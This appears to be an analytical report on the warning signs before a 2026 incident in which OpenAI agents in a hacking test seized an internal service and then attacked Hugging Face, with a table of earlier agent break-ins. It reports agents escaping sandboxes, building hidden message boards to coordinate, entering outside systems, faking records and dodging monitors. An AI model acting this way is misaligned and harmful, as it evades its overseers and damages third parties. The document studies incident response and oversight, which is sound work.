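On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use made the service fail.

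Responders then found the takeover, shut the service down and cancelled the agents' credentials. They blocked the weaknesses they had found, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board using a different method.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point that the message board existed or why it mattered. Its responders had identified the board eight days before they shut the service down, so escalation failed within a single company. OpenAI then fixed the software flaw but not the agents' tendency to look for another way through. Similarly, after 1977, the staff at Davis-Besse fixed the valve's circuit but did nothing about the operators' habit of turning down the pumps.

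OpenAI measured this tendency after the attack by using AI models to search millions of old training and test records. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results this way, which reinforced the behaviour. The research model was also in training during the weeks when the first message board was open, so the events of May probably helped cause those of July. A chart of these rates made in June would have been a better warning than any single report.

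The best argument that the warnings were easy to miss is that the agents were taking a hacking test. An alarm about agents scanning a network means much less when their job is to break into software. Responders had an innocent explanation that was true but incomplete, much as officials before Pearl Harbor had evidence for several wrong interpretations. OpenAI now says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it notes that this is a judgment made in hindsight.

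METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in its catalogue, but this depended on someone using the monitoring. OpenAI already had a system that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, though it had used the system mainly on internal coding work. OpenAI says the version it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

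Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the story of these warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal scope as starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The events of May and OpenAI's response were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, although the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

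### Earlier events and when outsiders heard of them

OpenAI was not the only developer whose agents had broken into real systems. The table lists events that preceded the attack, or in a few cases overlapped it, with two dates for each. The last column shows how far the warning had got inside the organisation that held the evidence.

| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned | How far the warning got |
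|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, catalogued by METR | Up to spring 2026 | Spring 2026 | Read and published |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered real systems during a test | January | 9 September | Recorded, apparently unread |
| OpenAI agents tried to copy data from Australian and American databases | From March or earlier | September | Unclear |
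| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | April to July | 30 July | Recorded, apparently unread |
| Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | May | 18 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May | Early September | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents built a message board and reached the internet | 12 to 26 May | August | Read, not acted on |
| OpenAI agents entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 10 September (government), 24 September (public) | Apparently read, not passed on |
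| OpenAI agents took over a service inside the company | 26 June | 26 August | Read, not acted on |
| The same service failed from overuse | 4 July | 26 August | Read, partly acted on |
| An earlier OpenAI model posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, against its instructions | Before 20 July | 20 July | Read and acted on, since OpenAI paused the model |

Apart from METR's cases, outsiders learned of every event in the table after the attack. They learned of the Opus 4.6 case about eight months after it happened. According to Goryachev, a blogger who writes about AI security, Anthropic missed it in a first review of its records and found it in a second. The model had broken its simulated target and then looked for others on the open internet, where it collected credentials and changed system settings.

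According to *The agent did exactly what we asked*, a blog post by the investor Alumni Ventures, none of the victims of the three break-ins found by the first review had noticed them, so they could not have raised the alarm. The review found three of the four incidents now known, so its sensitivity was at most 75%, and it will be lower if more incidents are found.

Google's case happened because the testers had invented a target whose web address belonged to a real company and an error had left the test connected to the internet, according to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*, a newsletter. Gemini guessed its way into one company's system and used published credentials to enter two others. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, relays a Reuters report from September that tied OpenAI's agents to the German website.

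The Australian case is the most troubling of those outside OpenAI's own network because the victim was a government. OpenAI's agents reached both public and non-public files on the portal, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency that runs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. AI Central reports that OpenAI detected the activity about three months before telling anyone in Australia, which would mean that someone at OpenAI knew in June that its agents had entered a foreign government's system.

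These delays were not unusual. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list by the security company Manifold of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. If OpenAI had taken 70 days to disclose the unauthorised internet access of 26 May, the public would have learned of it on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

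### What the public databases held before 11 July

Nobody had published anything about ten of the eleven events in the table before 11 July, so they could not have been in the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor, and better sorting of the two collections would not have found them.

METR's cases are the exception, because just over half of them came from public documents. But those were mainly Anthropic's system cards, and both databases rely largely on the news, so probably few of the cases became entries.

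Both collections recorded cases of this kind after journalists began to write about them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in late July, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Its editor drew on the Institute's report and stories by Reuters, the Washington Post and the newsletter Transformer. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* records the break-ins that began in April and mentions the temporary halt in training that followed, so the software must have written it well after the break-ins.

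By 11 July, a careful reader of METR's catalogue could have learned that agents from several developers would get around restrictions and sometimes hide it. METR's view that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running against a determined shutdown still seems sound, since OpenAI did shut its agents down. But METR's readers had no way to learn that agents at OpenAI had begun to cooperate, which allowed them to do things none could have managed alone.

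### Buried, uncollected or ignored

For anyone outside the companies, Kahn's explanation of Pearl Harbor fits this attack much better than Wohlstetter's. The decisive evidence was in company records that no one had turned into a report. More reviewers or better scoring for the public databases would not have helped.

Neither explanation quite fits what happened inside the companies. Anthropic's systems had stored the evidence, but apparently nobody looked at it until after the attack on Hugging Face. This is close to Wohlstetter's problem, because the few affected runs were mixed in with a great many ordinary ones. Anthropic's second review shows that even a search for exactly this kind of event can miss one.

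A tool had flagged the warning sign and OpenAI's responders on 27 June had traced it to its source, so they did not have to pick it out from many false alarms. They saw what the agents were doing and judged it acceptable. The nearest comparison is the lieutenant who told Hawaii's radar operators not to worry, but he had misidentified the aircraft, whereas OpenAI's responders identified the agents correctly.

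A duty to report near misses might have helped, depending on its deadline. If the rules in California, New York and the EU had all been in force and had covered the takeover that responders traced on 27 June, a report would have been due in New York by 30 June (72 hours), under the EU code by 2 July (five days for cybersecurity breaches), and in California by 12 July (15 days), the second day of the attack. Reports of what the internal team saw in late May would have reached all three authorities by mid-June. Even then, an official would have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop its tests, which its own staff did not do.

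OpenAI acted on a warning when it paused the earlier model that had posted to GitHub. Posting to GitHub was less dangerous than taking over an internal service, but outsiders could see it, and it plainly broke an instruction. Responders may find it easier to stop an agent that breaks an explicit rule than one that does something nobody thought to forbid.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

The events in the table are a small and unrepresentative part of what developers have since found in their own records. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

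The number covers cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, setting up a message board, hijacking a website, getting around a guardrail or trying to avoid a monitor. It includes failed attempts. The incidents happened both in internal tests and in real use, and in some of the tests the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have done any harm outside the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack on Hugging Face was the most severe incident the company had seen.

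A total like this does not require a high rate of misbehaviour. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies run hundreds of thousands of tests on their models, or more. If companies ran 500,000 tests and models did something problematic in 5% of them (an invented rate), there would be 25,000 incidents. Anthropic has published one real rate, for a test that its Opus 5.5 model could complete only by escaping its sandbox. The model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

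METR's catalogue had 44 cases in the spring, and Manifold's list had 59 at the end of October. If developers are now investigating even 20,000 incidents, the two lists together hold at most about one in 200 of them. Some of the rest may be trivial and others more serious than anything published, but outsiders cannot tell how many are of each kind. Developers now have to decide which incidents to examine first. Altman said that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

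### Why one attack cannot show how good the warnings were

This evidence doesn't show that message boards and sandbox escapes reliably predict attacks. I have described only warnings that came before a known attack, and the table leaves out every similar event that wasn't followed by one.

Security specialists know of many such events. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a 2019 breakout at Horizon3.ai, a company that builds agents to test its customers' defences. A prototype running on a founder's home network logged in to a device with its default password, got through a badly configured firewall and scanned systems outside the network, but nothing worse followed. Horizon3.ai's chief executive, Snehal Antani, said that the big laboratories' alarm was causing "a collective eye roll" among practitioners.

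The rates vary too much between tests for any one of them to serve as a base rate. In the British tests of late July, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). In Anthropic's records, the rate was about one in 23,500. The British testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and did not tell them to stay off it, so the two figures measure very different things. None of these runs led to anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

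Some of the apparent precursors may also have had no connection with the attack. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this incident to the July attack, despite the resemblance. The two may share a cause if training had taught several models to use credentials they found, but the resemblance alone does not prove it.

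What can be worked out without a base rate is how likely an attack would have to be before stopping a test made sense:

stop the test if: chance of an attack × cost of an attack > cost of stopping

If pausing a test costs $50,000 in staff and computer time, and an attack on another company costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above one in 200. Both figures are invented, but pausing an internal test probably costs much less than an attack on another company. The responders on 27 June should therefore probably have stopped the run even if they thought an attack very unlikely.

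OpenAI has since changed its default in this direction. It now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Learning how many false alarms this will produce would require counting how often similar behaviour occurred in training without leading to an attack. METR has asked for the access independent researchers would need to make that count, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

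Experts still interpret the attack differently, but their views are compatible. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, several say the summer's incidents came from preventable mistakes in how people had built the tests. One of the three outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. A careless network setting can explain how an agent got out, but not why hundreds of agents then attacked a company together.

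### What came out between August and December

Later disclosures suggest that detection has improved faster than the ability to stop an agent. In May and June, the warnings had gone unheeded for weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got past network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this incident.

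Faster disclosure is possible. Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on 4 August, about a week after its tests ended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the Institute also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and notify the people the agents had contacted.

But public accounts still leave out much of what a reviewer needs. In Manifold's list, only 12% of disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. The Agent Incident Registry had similar gaps.

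Pho reports that California had put the attack below the reporting threshold of SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that none of the summer's incidents had triggered the law. Nobody had died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage near the $1 billion mark.

The law may not exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, says it expressly does. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that agents that faked their own records used deception against OpenAI's controls. The state's reading is still defensible, because OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to fool human reviewers, not only the automated scorer, and because the law also requires a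 materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Governor Newsom's office defended SB 53, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", Mission Local reports. Other officials used existing powers. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. California sued in November.
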